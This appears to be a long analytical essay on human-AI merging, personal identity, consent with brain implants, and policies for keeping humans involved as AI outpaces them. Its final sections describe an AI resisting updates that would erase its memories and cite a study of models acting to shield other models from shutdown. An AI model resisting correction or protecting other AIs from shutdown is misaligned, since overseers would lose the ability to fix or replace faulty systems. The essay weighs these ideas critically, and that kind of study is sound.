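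A company or regulator could directly measure part of a human reviewer's influence by replacing a random sample of her answers with different ones, in a simulation where nobody would get hurt, and counting how often the system's final decision changed. If only three of 1,000 decisions changed, she would have very little influence, even if the company recorded a human review of every one. If 300 changed, she would have a good deal, but only over the questions the system selected for her.

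## Whether a person who merges with AI remains a person

Swapping a reviewer's answers can measure her influence only while her judgement is clearly separate from the machine's. Supporters of merging with AI want to end that separation because they think people who merge will keep more control than people who stay separate.

### The case for merging

Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known case for merging in a 2017 essay, *The Merge*. He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, because only one can, and that joining humans and AI into one team whose members care about each other would avoid this. The alternative he described was for humanity to be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing more to do, so in this scenario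 humans would become obsolete. Elon Musk had used the image in a 2014 post, and Arena's *The Silicon Man* quotes an April 2025 post in which Musk called this outcome increasingly likely.

Altman's idea of a merge is broad enough to include both electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. These are odd examples for an optimist, since in both the machine mostly influences the person. A merge would prevent conflict only if the person and the AI had compatible goals, which joining them doesn't guarantee. The Nation (2026) contrasts Altman's essay with his more recent statement that he wants tools to "augment and elevate people", not replace them.

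Musk's main reason for building Neuralink's implant is to speed up communication between people and AI. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he said that even a friendly AI would get bored waiting for a person to produce a few words, and compared the AI's experience to "talking to a tree". He also suggested that people could supply the AI with will. In his account, the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system, a group of older brain structures involved in emotion and desire, but spends much of its effort keeping the limbic system happy. He sees phones and computers as a third layer that serves the other two, and thinks a friendly AI might do the same. The anatomy is oversimplified, but the proposal only requires that a less intelligent part can direct a more intelligent one.

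In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, worries that people who live alongside superintelligent AIs will end up as pets, even if the AIs are kind. He would rather connect people more closely with machines, first through brain-computer interfaces and perhaps eventually by uploading minds. He argues that this would be safer, because if a person takes part in every step of a decision, there is less reason to hand the planning to an AI and less chance that the AI pursues something nobody wanted.

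Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thinks people may be able to merge with AI without implants. His essay *Humanity's Next Leap* (2024) compares AI to writing, which changed how people think by letting them look at their own thoughts. He focuses on wearable devices for several reasons, including medical, security and economic ones. The signals these devices pick up through the skull are crude, but AI is good at extracting meaning from crude signals. For example, it can detect signs of disease in a recorded cough. A device that could read enough of someone's brain activity might turn a half-formed idea for an essay into instructions for an AI to write it.

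Ball admits that nobody knows whether such devices would let people keep pace with AI. He worries most about whether anyone could opt out, since people who merged would probably outcompete those who didn't. He thinks governments would have to protect the people who refused.

### What companies have shown in people

About a hundred people worldwide have received an implanted brain-computer interface in a clinical trial, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). More than 30 of them have Neuralink's implant. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that US regulators have allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that could support an application to sell the device, which is still experimental. In July 2024, Musk forecast a thousand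 patients by 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*.

Brain implants like Neuralink's let people control machines. Noland Arbaugh, the company's first recipient, is paralysed from the neck down and uses his implant to move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. In *The Merge*, a profile for LIFE magazine, Vance calls him "the closest thing we have to a cyborg". Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which collects the company's own figures, reports that participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, and that one medical student uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day.

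Other teams have comparable results. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a participant who typed 22 words a minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. In September Paradromics (2026), a rival of Neuralink, announced that its first participant had used her implant to answer open-ended questions in her own words and talk to her grandchildren on the phone.

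The nearest thing to a merge with AI is a Neuralink prototype that lets one participant direct an agent to carry out tasks on a computer. The agent is based on Grok, an AI model from Musk's company xAI. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that Neuralink has published no detailed data on how accurately or reliably this works. The participant uses the implant to give the agent orders that other people would type, so it replaces a keyboard. Nothing published so far shows a person and an AI thinking as one, or an implant making a healthy person more intelligent.

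The companies promise much more. Musk predicts faster communication, and Neuralink plans an implant called Blindsight that would send images directly to the visual part of the brain. Clubic reports that no patient has received one.

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, has raised $252 million. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that brain-computer interfaces will let anyone "seamlessly interact with AI". Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* reports that the company plans to observe neurons with ultrasound and add proteins that make the neurons' signals clearer. Getting the proteins into the neurons would presumably require gene therapy, and no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain.

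Merge Labs had announced no results in people by late 2026. Infobae reports that its forerunner, Forest Neurotech, used ultrasound to detect signals linked to hearing in patients with brain injuries. But ultrasound measures blood flow, which lags behind neural activity by one to two seconds (Zhang, 2026, *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*). Systems that use ultrasound both to read brain activity and to change it are still at the proof-of-concept stage.

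### A fixed human part beside a growing machine

Suppose better devices do eventually join a person and a machine closely. The machine part can keep growing, while the human part stays roughly the same size. Suppose also that each decision at first takes an hour of human thinking and an hour of machine thinking, that the machine doubles its speed every year, and that a rival machine has no human step.

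| Years | Human share of thinking capacity | Time per decision with the person | Time per decision without her | Decisions she can join if the machine doesn't wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 hours | 1 hour | All |
| 5 | 3% | 1 hour 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 in 32 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1 hour | 3.5 seconds | 1 in 1,024 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1 hour | 3 milliseconds | 1 in a million |

If every decision waits for the person, the person and machine together can never work more than twice as fast as they did at the start, however much the machine improves. They keep up with their rivals if the machine doesn't wait, but after ten years the person takes part in less than 0.1 per cent of their decisions.

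A faster connection to the AI would not help much. If a person spends 50 minutes of an hour thinking and 10 minutes communicating, a perfect interface saves 10 minutes. Musk's argument about bandwidth and Buterin's about tighter feedback both concern those 10 minutes. The safety benefit Buterin describes also depends on the person taking part in every step, which slows the work.

Musk's idea of people as a source of will is a better answer, because a person who does a small share of the thinking can still have a large share of the influence. If a person makes only one decision in 1,024, that decision might set the goals for the rest. Similarly, the majority owner of a company can change its direction in an afternoon, although the employees do nearly all the work.

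A company's owner can hire auditors and dismiss managers, but a person inside a joint mind would depend on the machine part to choose which decisions reached her, describe the options and report what happened afterwards. The limbic system is also a less encouraging model than Musk suggests. It keeps its influence over the cortex partly because the two evolved together in one body and neither can replace the other. If a machine had the job of keeping someone's limbic system happy, stimulating it might be easier than doing what she wanted.

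Engineers could also speed up the human part by replacing or extending brain tissue with faster hardware. The human part would then no longer slow the machine down, but it might no longer be the same person.

### Whether the person survives

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that merging with AI could end the life of the person who hoped to benefit from it. Before buying a radical enhancement, a person should know what makes someone the same person over time, and philosophers disagree about that.

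Many supporters of the merge assume that a person is a pattern of memories and ways of thinking that could run on any suitable hardware. Schneider objects that a pattern can be copied. Suppose a machine scanned the connected worker's brain and built an exact duplicate in another room. The duplicate would have her pattern but wouldn't be her, so having the pattern isn't enough to be her. A supporter could add that the pattern must also continue without a break in the same place. This rules out the duplicate, but an enhancement alters the pattern, and a large enough change might leave somebody else in her body. Schneider also points out that nobody knows whether microchips can support consciousness. If they can't, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for it would end her experience, even if her body kept talking.

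One reply is that people survive large changes if the changes happen gradually. A woman of fifty has few of the memories or opinions she had at five, but a chain of overlapping memories, intentions and habits connects the two. Philosophers call this psychological continuity. On this view, a person could also survive a gradual merge with AI.

Another reply relies on a thought experiment in which a brain's neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that do exactly what the old cells did. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that consciousness would probably survive this. If it faded gradually, the person would at some stage experience only a dull pink but sincerely report bright red, while reasoning normally. He found it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about her own experience. The argument covers only replacements that leave the brain working as before, but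 merging with AI is supposed to change how it works.

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), questioned whether survival in the strict sense is what people should care about. He imagined surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body, so that two people woke up with his memories and character. He could not be identical to both, since they were different people. But he thought it would be strange to regard this as bad as death, because each half would preserve everything a single successful transplant would have preserved. He concluded that what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness (the number of direct links such as memories and lasting intentions), rather than identity.

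Connectedness can disappear while continuity remains. Suppose a merge replaces one in a thousand of the connected worker's remaining links to her original self every day. She would hardly notice a difference from one day to the next, so continuity would be preserved. But about 69 per cent of the original links would remain after a year, and less than 3 per cent after ten years. Parfit thought connectedness was more important than continuity, so by his standard very little of what mattered to her at the start would remain.

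In a 1971 paper, he also considered fusion, in which two people become one. Their compatible wishes can coexist in the new person. Where their wishes conflict, equally strong ones cancel out, and a stronger one survives in a weaker form. If the machine in a merge has stronger or more numerous goals than the human, few of her wishes that conflict with those goals would survive.

Some philosophers, including Eric Olson, hold instead that a person is a living human animal. On this view, the connected worker would survive anything that kept her body alive, even if the system had replaced all her goals. She could survive in this sense and still be absorbed into the system, so an observer can find out whether she still acts as a separate agent without settling what personal identity is.

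### Minds that extend beyond the head

A person might also have begun to merge with AI without an implant. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga, another visitor, remembers it. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers argued that it is part of his mind. They required that he nearly always have it with him, be able to use it easily and trust it automatically. They also suggested, less confidently, that he should have consciously accepted the information at some point.

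The connected worker's system meets these conditions poorly. She has it for only eight hours a day, and she has never seen much of what it contains, let alone accepted it. A personal AI that she had carried since childhood would come closer. Critics such as Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reject this approach, arguing that a tool can be connected to a mind without being part of it. If Clark and Chalmers are right, their reasoning may also apply in reverse. A system that always has a worker available and automatically accepts her answers could use her as Otto uses his notebook, and nothing in that relationship would give her wishes any weight.

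In *Position: AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) propose that developers treat AI as part of the user's self. They think safety depends on how the user and the AI regulate each other, with people responsible for goals and value judgements. They warn of "cognitive surrender", in which someone hands over her judgement without reflection, and suggest measuring how often her conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions. But a person might agree with a good adviser for good reasons, so rare disagreement doesn't prove surrender. The proposal also suits an AI that belongs to the user better than one that belongs to her employer, because the employer would then own part of her self and could withdraw it.

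### Joined brains and divided ones

In *Coalescing Minds* (2012), Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola imagined a much closer connection through an exocortex, an artificial extension that works with the brain as smoothly as the brain's own parts work with each other. They argued that the cortex might learn to use an artificial area because it processes different kinds of information in broadly similar ways and its areas learn to use one another's signals. As the biological brain aged, more and more of a person's memory and personality could move to the exocortex.

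If two people linked their exocortices, they might just communicate better, or share some memories while remaining separate. Sotala and Valpola thought that with enough connections, the two people's minds could become one. They compared this to reversing a split-brain operation, in which surgeons cut the corpus callosum to treat severe epilepsy. The corpus callosum joins the two halves of the brain with about 200 million fibres, while Neuralink's implant has only about 1,000 electrodes.

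Split-brain patients are the main evidence that one mind can divide. In classic experiments by Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others, a patient would say he had seen nothing when a word was shown only to his right hemisphere, because speech usually depends on the left. But his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, could still pick out the matching object. Some researchers concluded that splitting the brain leaves two centres of consciousness. In 2017, however, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could indicate, in speech or with either hand, where an object had appeared anywhere in their field of view, although they could not compare objects on opposite sides. Pinto's team interpreted this as one conscious person with divided perception. Most patients also behave like one person outside the laboratory.

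Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their brains. Their family and doctors report that each can sense some of what the other sees, tastes or feels. They still have different personalities and preferences, and they disagree with each other. Most of what is publicly known about them comes from journalists and documentaries rather than controlled tests.

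If the reports are accurate, two brains can share a good deal of experience without becoming one person. But the twins' brains grew together from before birth, and an adult who connected to a machine might react differently. Neither the twins nor the split-brain patients are evidence of what happens when one side of the connection can be redesigned.

### Four tests for absorption

Four questions help detect whether the connected worker has been absorbed: can she refuse, can she disconnect and still function, does she have goals the system did not set, and does she have one continuing point of view? The table compares her with the man in Constantin's report who works full time through a speech implant, and with a permanently housed brain.

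| | Connected worker at the start | Man with a speech implant | Permanently housed brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can refuse? | Yes, by unplugging | Yes | No |
| Can disconnect and function? | Yes | Yes, but he loses his clearest speech | No |
| Has goals the system did not set? | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Has one continuing point of view? | Yes, if she remembers her shifts | Yes | Probably |

A refusal counts only if it changes what the system does. The connected worker can unplug, even if she can't refuse one task and accept another. Losing the power to refuse doesn't by itself mean she has been absorbed into the system, since a prisoner can't refuse either and is still a separate person who wants to get out.

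Someone could test whether the connected worker can manage alone by watching her go without the link for a month and comparing her with how she was before she took the job. The comparison matters because dependence can be harmless. The man with the speech implant would lose a great deal without it, but only because he had already lost his voice to ALS. If the worker could no longer plan a week or follow a conversation without the link, then the link would have caused her to lose abilities she once had.

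Her goals are harder to judge, because everybody gets goals from parents, friends, employers and advertisements. If she starts asking for a ninth hour, she may want the money, or the link may have made ordinary life seem dull. A useful check is whether she still wants the extra hour after a month away and after learning how the system affected her. She fails the test if her wishes change whenever the company updates the system and she can't revise them herself.

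A continuing point of view requires the person at work and the person at home to be the same person. In the television series *Severance* (2022–), an implant separates employees' memories of work from the rest of their lives. The person at home can resign, but the person at work remembers only work and cannot leave without the other's consent. If the connected worker forgot each shift when it ended, her sixteen free hours would do little for whoever had spent the other eight at work. A shared point of view would fail the test for a different reason if she could no longer tell which thoughts were hers.

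The test of goals is the most directly relevant of the four to absorption. The narrator of Gaiman's "Goliath" has a continuing point of view, but he would fail this test if the machines designed his gratitude.

### Consent when the device can write

The easiest way to find out whether the connected worker wants to continue is to ask her, and her answer is fairly trustworthy if the device only reads her brain. Suppose 90 per cent of workers who benefit from the job say they want to renew their contracts, and so do 30 per cent of those it harms. If an inspector starts by giving her a 50 per cent chance of being in the group that benefits, a "yes" raises that chance to 75 per cent (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3)). If the device can also write to her brain, and makes harmed workers say yes 90 per cent of the time as well, the chance stays at 50 per cent whichever answer she gives.

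This could happen without anyone intending harm. A company might add mild stimulation to relieve boredom, and its workers might be glad of it. But someone who no longer feels bored has lost one of the usual signs that a job is bad for her. *The Borg are coming*, a short forum post, points out that whoever designs and installs such an implant decides where and when it reads and writes. At the extreme, it imagines people who cannot think a forbidden thought.

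Existing treatments can change what people want. Avvenire's *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026) describes a study in which patients with severe opioid addiction received 20 minutes of ultrasound aimed at the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. Their craving was lower for up to 90 days. These patients presumably wanted to crave opioids less, but a device that can weaken one desire might be misused to weaken others.

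Doctors have faced the problem of consent with deep brain stimulation, which sends current through implanted electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease. A Dutch team led by Albert Leentjens reported in 2004 on a man whose stimulator let him move but made him manic. He was mentally competent but bedridden when it was off. While it was off, the doctors asked him to decide, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

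It is sensible to switch the device off before asking a connected worker whether she wants to return, but its effects may continue after the current stops. If they last as long as the change in opioid craving did, an hour after her shift would be far too soon to ask, and the company would have to wait about three months. If years of use had reshaped her brain, perhaps no waiting period would be long enough. She might also feel so miserable without the link that her answer reflected withdrawal rather than a considered wish to return.

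Ordinary persuasion, like brain stimulation, changes what people want, and a company can influence its workers through pay and praise. But a worker can think about an argument and notice that a bonus is meant to keep her. She can't examine a pulse of stimulation in the same way, because she may experience its effect only as a feeling of her own.

The company could ask her before the first connection, when the device cannot have influenced her, but she doesn't yet know what the work is like or how it will change her. Once she knows, an observer can trust her answer only with independent evidence of what the device has written.

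## What could hold the arrangement in place

Once the connected worker costs more than she contributes, her company gains by letting her go, so she will stay only if something other than her usefulness keeps her there. A law could require her presence, an agreement could stop rivals from undercutting her employer, or the machines could come to care about her. Shares in the machines and a right to disconnect would protect her whether or not she kept the job.

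### Petrol attendants in New Jersey

New Jersey's gas stations are a small, long-lasting example of required human participation. The state has banned drivers from filling their own tanks since 1949, according to NBC Philadelphia's *Proposed bill could let New Jersey drivers pump their own gas*, so an attendant has to do it. Oregon had a similar ban for 72 years before its legislature voted to end it, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Jersey is about to be the only state where customers can’t* (2023) reported. Drivers in every other state can fill their tanks without an attendant.

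New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol still has powerful defenders. The Assembly Speaker, Craig Coughlin, does not expect a bill to allow self-service to reach a vote while he is speaker, and warns that such a change would cause thousands of people to lose their jobs (Lakewood Alerts, *New Jersey Assembly Leader Slams Door on Self-Serve Gas Push*). Jon Bramnick, a state senator who wants to allow self-service, told CBS News that he had heard from a lot of people who don't want to pump their own petrol. The state senate received another bill to allow it in January 2026 (LegiPlex, *New Jersey Senate Bill S1047*, 2026).

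The rule led some stations to close pumps in 2022 because they couldn't hire enough attendants, as Michigan Public's *Amid high gas prices, N.J. weighs lifting its self-service gas ban* (2022) reported. But it costs each driver little. If an attendant costs $20 an hour and fills ten cars in that time, each driver pays $2, which is hardly worth driving to Pennsylvania to save. Every station in the state has to follow the same rule, so none loses customers to a local rival without attendants, and an inspector can see from the road whether anybody is breaking it.

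The connected worker has none of these advantages. Her company's customers can buy computation from another country in a fraction of a second, and they can't tell from the result whether a person took part.

### Decisions that a person has to make

Some laws already require a human decision. Under the European Union's data protection rules, people can usually refuse to let software alone make decisions that have serious effects on them. Since January 2025, only a doctor or another licensed health professional can refuse treatment as medically unnecessary on behalf of a health insurer in California. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems. For some systems that identify people from a distance, it will also require two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

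These laws could keep people from becoming obsolete, but a company can obey them without giving those people anything useful to do. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. At that speed, one person could process 24,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift. A company with 100,000 decisions a day would need only five workers, compared with 209 if each decision took a minute.

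A stricter law could set a minimum time for each review, or have inspectors plant errors to check that reviewers notice them. That would preserve more jobs, but a careful reviewer also overrules some correct answers. Once the machine is much more accurate than she is, letting her overrule it makes the decisions worse. Her job would then need another justification, such as giving people someone to appeal to or keeping a human able to stop the system if it went badly wrong.

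Joseph Carlsmith argues in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025) that people will eventually be uncompetitive at almost every kind of work. He doesn't think keeping human labour important is the right long-term goal, and he argues that it would require massive constraints on competition.

### A levy that keeps doubling

A government could let companies choose whether to employ people and tax the ones that don't. Suppose the machine part of a product costs $1.00, and the human part adds $0.30 to the cost but nothing to the value. A company with people then spends $1.30 a unit, so a 30 per cent levy on the machine costs of its human-free rivals makes the two equal. In general:

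levy rate = cost of the human part ÷ cost of the machine part

If machines become cheaper and the worker's pay stays the same, the rate has to rise:

| Machine cost per unit | Cost with the human part | Levy needed | Levy saved by evading it, per $1 million spent on machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $1.30 | 30% | $300,000 |
| $0.50 | $0.80 | 60% | $600,000 |
| $0.25 | $0.55 | 120% | $1.2 million |

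After ten halvings, the levy would be more than 30,000 per cent. The government could instead charge a flat $0.30 a unit, so it wouldn't have to change the rate. But the temptation to avoid the tax would grow in the same way, because each dollar spent on machines would produce more units and so incur more tax. A company that wouldn't hire a tax lawyer to save $300,000 might hire several to save $1.2 million.

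The company might also move abroad. Suppose running the machines in a country without the levy costs 40 per cent more, because the power supply is poorer and customers are farther away. At first the company would spend $1.40 a unit abroad and $1.30 at home, so it would stay. Once the cost of running the machines had halved, it would spend $0.70 abroad and $0.80 at home, so it would leave, even though neither country had changed its rules.

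The government could charge the same levy on imports, but customs officers would have to know how a foreign company had produced each unit. Since the human part adds no value, they couldn't tell from the product. They would have to inspect the workplace or trust the seller's records, and a seller could hire a few people to sit at screens whenever inspectors came.

A simpler objection is that if the worker adds nothing, the government could tax every unit at $0.30 and give her the money. The product would cost the same, and she would have as much money and eight more hours a day to herself. A levy that keeps her at work makes sense only if her presence has some value that the product's price doesn't reflect, such as providing a check on the machines or giving her work she finds worth doing.

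### Shares in the machines

Ownership could replace a worker's wage. Carlsmith distinguishes between who does the work, whose values direct it and who or what it is meant to benefit. When a parent hires a security guard for a child, the guard does the work, the parent's values direct it and the child benefits. Similarly, AIs could do all the work while people decided what it was for. Human goals could then remain competitive even if human labour didn't, though Carlsmith finds this picture strange and questionable in many ways.

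The connected worker would need about $390,000 in shares paying dividends of 4 per cent to live at the American poverty guideline of $15,650 a year. If she saved $5,000 a year and reinvested her dividends at the same rate, it would take her 36 years. Her wages could collapse well before then, so most people would need the government to give them a stake.

Alaska has run a modest scheme of this kind since 1982, paying residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help reduce a budget deficit, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature had to approve the money each year. Residents had no claim to the money that the government couldn't reduce, so their payments fell even though they hadn't become less productive or broken any rule.

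Giving people their own shares avoids that problem, but people can sell them. In 1992 Russia began distributing vouchers that citizens could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of owners gained control of much of the country's industry. A government could ban the sale of shares, but then someone with a medical bill couldn't sell her most valuable possession to pay it.

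Owners could also decide to keep human workers. If each worker cost $43,750 a year more than she contributed, as in the earlier example, a company that made $1 million a year before that expense could keep 22 of them without losing money. If the workers owned the company, they would be funding their jobs from their own dividends, and rivals that reinvested their profits instead would grow faster.

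All of these schemes depend on courts and governments enforcing the owners' claims. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, helped organise a workshop in July 2025 on which social arrangements might last after AGI. Duvenaud (2025) wrote in *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* that nobody had proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests were respected, and that the best plan still seemed to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

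### The right to disconnect

Exit rights guard against absorption. If the connected worker can unplug without the company's permission, take a long break and return to ordinary life, she has a chance to notice that the link is changing her. The off switch has to work even if the company's software fails or the company objects. She also needs access to a doctor who can maintain or remove the implant without the company's help, because the implant stays in her skull if she quits.

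Limits on working hours would protect the sixteen hours she spends outside the system. The EU limits the average working week to 48 hours and requires 11 hours of rest in every 24, although member states can let individual workers agree to exceed the weekly limit. Such a rule should be easier to enforce for her than for an office worker who answers emails at home, because the system can record every second of linked time. But the company holds those records, so inspectors would need a copy it couldn't alter. Letting her agree to exceed the limit would also be risky if the device can increase her wish to stay.

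Chile went further than any other country in 2021, when it amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. The Supreme Court applied the amendment in August 2023, in a case brought by Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted it. Girardi had bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv. He complained that the company stored his brain data and that he couldn't access his recordings without a paid licence. The court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told Chilean authorities to examine whether the device complied with the law.

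The case shows that a court can enforce rights over brain data against a foreign company. But Girardi was a customer whose headset only read signals, and he could take it off. He didn't depend on Emotiv for his income. A connected worker might get her recordings deleted but lose her job, and deletion would come too late if the company had already trained a model on them.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. It warns against using the technology to monitor employees' productivity and calls for explicit consent and transparency. It isn't legally binding, so a worker couldn't use it to sue her employer unless her country turned it into law.

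Exit rights also don't help someone who wants to stay. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had an implant that warned her of seizures, and she came to regard it as part of herself. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, surgeons removed the implant against her wishes, although she and her husband had tried to buy it. If the connected worker's company no longer needs her, it will readily let her disconnect. If she wants to stay connected, she would need a right to keep the device, or at least help adjusting to life without it.

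### Agreements strong enough to stop competition

National rules on levies and working hours are vulnerable to countries that don't adopt them. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, and gives the rise of agriculture as a past example. Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a strong advantage for defenders.

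A defensive advantage would let a country keep an inefficient arrangement because richer neighbours couldn't conquer it. Suppose a country that requires human participation grows by 2 per cent a year and its rival grows by 5. If the two start equal and an attacker needs three times the defender's resources, the first country is safe for 38 years. If an attacker needs a hundred times the defender's resources, it is safe for 159. So the advantage protects the country for a time, but it can do so indefinitely only if conquest stays impossible at any ratio of resources or the rival's growth slows down.

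Coordination is easier when competition hurts everyone involved. Carlsmith's example is an arms race in which both sides would rather have smaller arsenals. An enforceable agreement would similarly help companies that valued their workers but feared being undercut. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases. But an agreement offers nothing to what he calls "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Preventing them from taking over would require banning their creation or limiting how fast they could expand.

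Other participants in the July 2025 workshop disagreed about how much damage competition does. Duvenaud reports that the political scientist Morgan MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe arguing that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, reports the talk's conclusion that even a harmless-looking technology can reduce people's wellbeing if it gives an advantage to institutions that restrict wellbeing. Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI replied that with only two states, both can maintain their citizens' welfare in equilibrium.

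Each additional state in an agreement is also one more that could break it. Suppose each member has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the agreement in any year, independently of the others, and one breach ends it. An agreement between two members has a 67 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. With 50 members, the chance is about one in 23,000. Real agreements can survive some cheating if the other members detect and punish it, but the human part of a computation is hard to see.

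A single authority would remove the problem of outside rivals. Nick Bostrom calls a world order with one decision-making agency at the top a singleton. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI, provided it could prevent threats to its own position. Such an authority could require every company on Earth to employ people, and no competitor could gain by refusing. The arrangement would last as long as the authority wanted to keep it, because no one else could change it.

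The same power could also preserve a terrible arrangement. People can sometimes flee a bad government, and a badly run state may fall behind its neighbours or lose its leader. A singleton would leave no other country to flee to or copy, and an AI in charge need not die. If it decided to keep people connected for twenty hours a day, nobody could overrule it. Carlsmith also fears that top-down control would lead to stagnation and incompetence, as monopoly often does, although he still thinks the best futures require considerable restraint on competition.

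A world government could reduce this danger if it had to renew its rules at fixed intervals. Bad rules would then be easier to remove, but so would good ones. If the human participation rule came up for renewal every 20 years and had a 90 per cent chance of passing each time, it would have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten votes.

### Whether AIs would cooperate with people

AIs might keep working with people without anyone forcing them. Beren Millidge made a hopeful case for cooperation at a second workshop, in San Diego in December 2025. The published talk, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Millidge, 2026), argues that competition produces cooperation, since groups that work together defeat individuals who don't. Human kindness and anger at cheats developed for this reason, so a society of competing AIs might develop something similar.

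Millidge lists the conditions that this kind of cooperation needs: roughly equal power, gains from working together, good communication, and enough memory to give everyone a reputation. The connected worker meets few of them. A worker who contributes nothing offers no gains, has much less power than the machines, and communicates at about ten bits a second. AIs could have excellent reasons to cooperate with one another without having any reason to include her.

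Millidge also imagines AIs merging into larger minds, perhaps ending in a singleton. Such a mind would have to appeal to the minds that joined it, so its values might combine theirs. He suggests using brain-computer interfaces to include people. But if the merged mind weighted its members by what they contributed, people with nothing to contribute would have little say in its values. People would do better to join early, while the AIs still needed them.

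The organisers held a third workshop in Berkeley in May 2026. The programme in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* still listed as an open question whether any equilibrium preserves uncompetitive human values. It also included a talk by David Krueger on how a pause in AGI development would work.

### AIs with something to lose

Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that selection favours AIs over humans, has since proposed a way to give AIs a selfish reason to protect people. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, treats an AI's identity as a pattern of information that other beings can partly share. The AI values an outcome by adding up everyone's wellbeing, weighted by how much of its pattern each one carries:

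value to the AI = sum of (connectedness × wellbeing)

An AI that has worked with one person for years would share memories and projects with her that exist nowhere else, so she would have a high connectedness score. If many AIs had such partners, an attack on humanity would threaten part of each AI's identity, and the AIs would join forces to stop it. Hendrycks calls this "distributed self-defense". He adds that an AI that abandoned its weaker partners would get a bad reputation among other AIs, because they would expect to become outdated one day too.

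The score depends on how many others hold the same information. In a simplified version of Hendrycks's formula, everyone who holds a piece of the pattern gets an equal share of the credit for it:

connectedness = sum of (size of each piece held ÷ number of holders) ÷ size of the whole pattern

Suppose an AI's pattern has 100 equal pieces. The connected worker and the AI both hold 30 of them, as memories of working together. She alone holds another 10, such as how she would react to something new. The AI holds the remaining 60. Her score is then 15 for her half of the shared memories plus 10 for what only she knows, or 25 per cent. The company can reduce it by copying the AI, by recording what only she knows, or by doing both:

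| AIs that hold the shared memories | Her score if 10 pieces remain hers alone | Her score if every AI has those too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 20% |
| 10 | 12.7% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.04% |

Copying weakens the bond, but when there are many copies, most of the harm comes from recording. A company has good commercial reasons to do both, since copies let it serve more customers and recordings let it train a replacement for her. Hendrycks recognises part of this danger. He argues that privacy and personalisation are safety measures, because a bond loses its force if a general system absorbs the history behind it.

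Worse, under the simplified formula, credit for memories that the worker and the AI both held passes to the AI if she dies. Once the AI has also recorded the 10 pieces that were hers alone, her death removes nothing from the pattern. The AI then loses nothing if the two were equally well off, and it gains if its own wellbeing was higher. Hendrycks offers a variant that gives more protection to individuals who would be hard to reconstruct, such as a spouse or the last speaker of a language, but it would help the worker less if the company had recorded her thoroughly.

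Replacing the AI would end the bond, because a new model without the old one's memories would have no reason to treat the worker differently from a stranger. An AI of the kind Hendrycks describes would resist an update that erased those memories. That resistance would help the worker, but it would also make a faulty AI harder to correct, and a company would probably prefer models that accept replacement.

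It is also unclear whether AIs would value people in this way. Hendrycks predicts that highly capable AIs will come to care about whoever shares their pattern, and cites a 2026 study in which models acted to protect other models from being shut down. Loyalty among AIs is not evidence of loyalty to humans, and might even work against humans. An AI that protected the worker's life and happiness would not need to protect her job, and might want her to leave if she was miserable at work.

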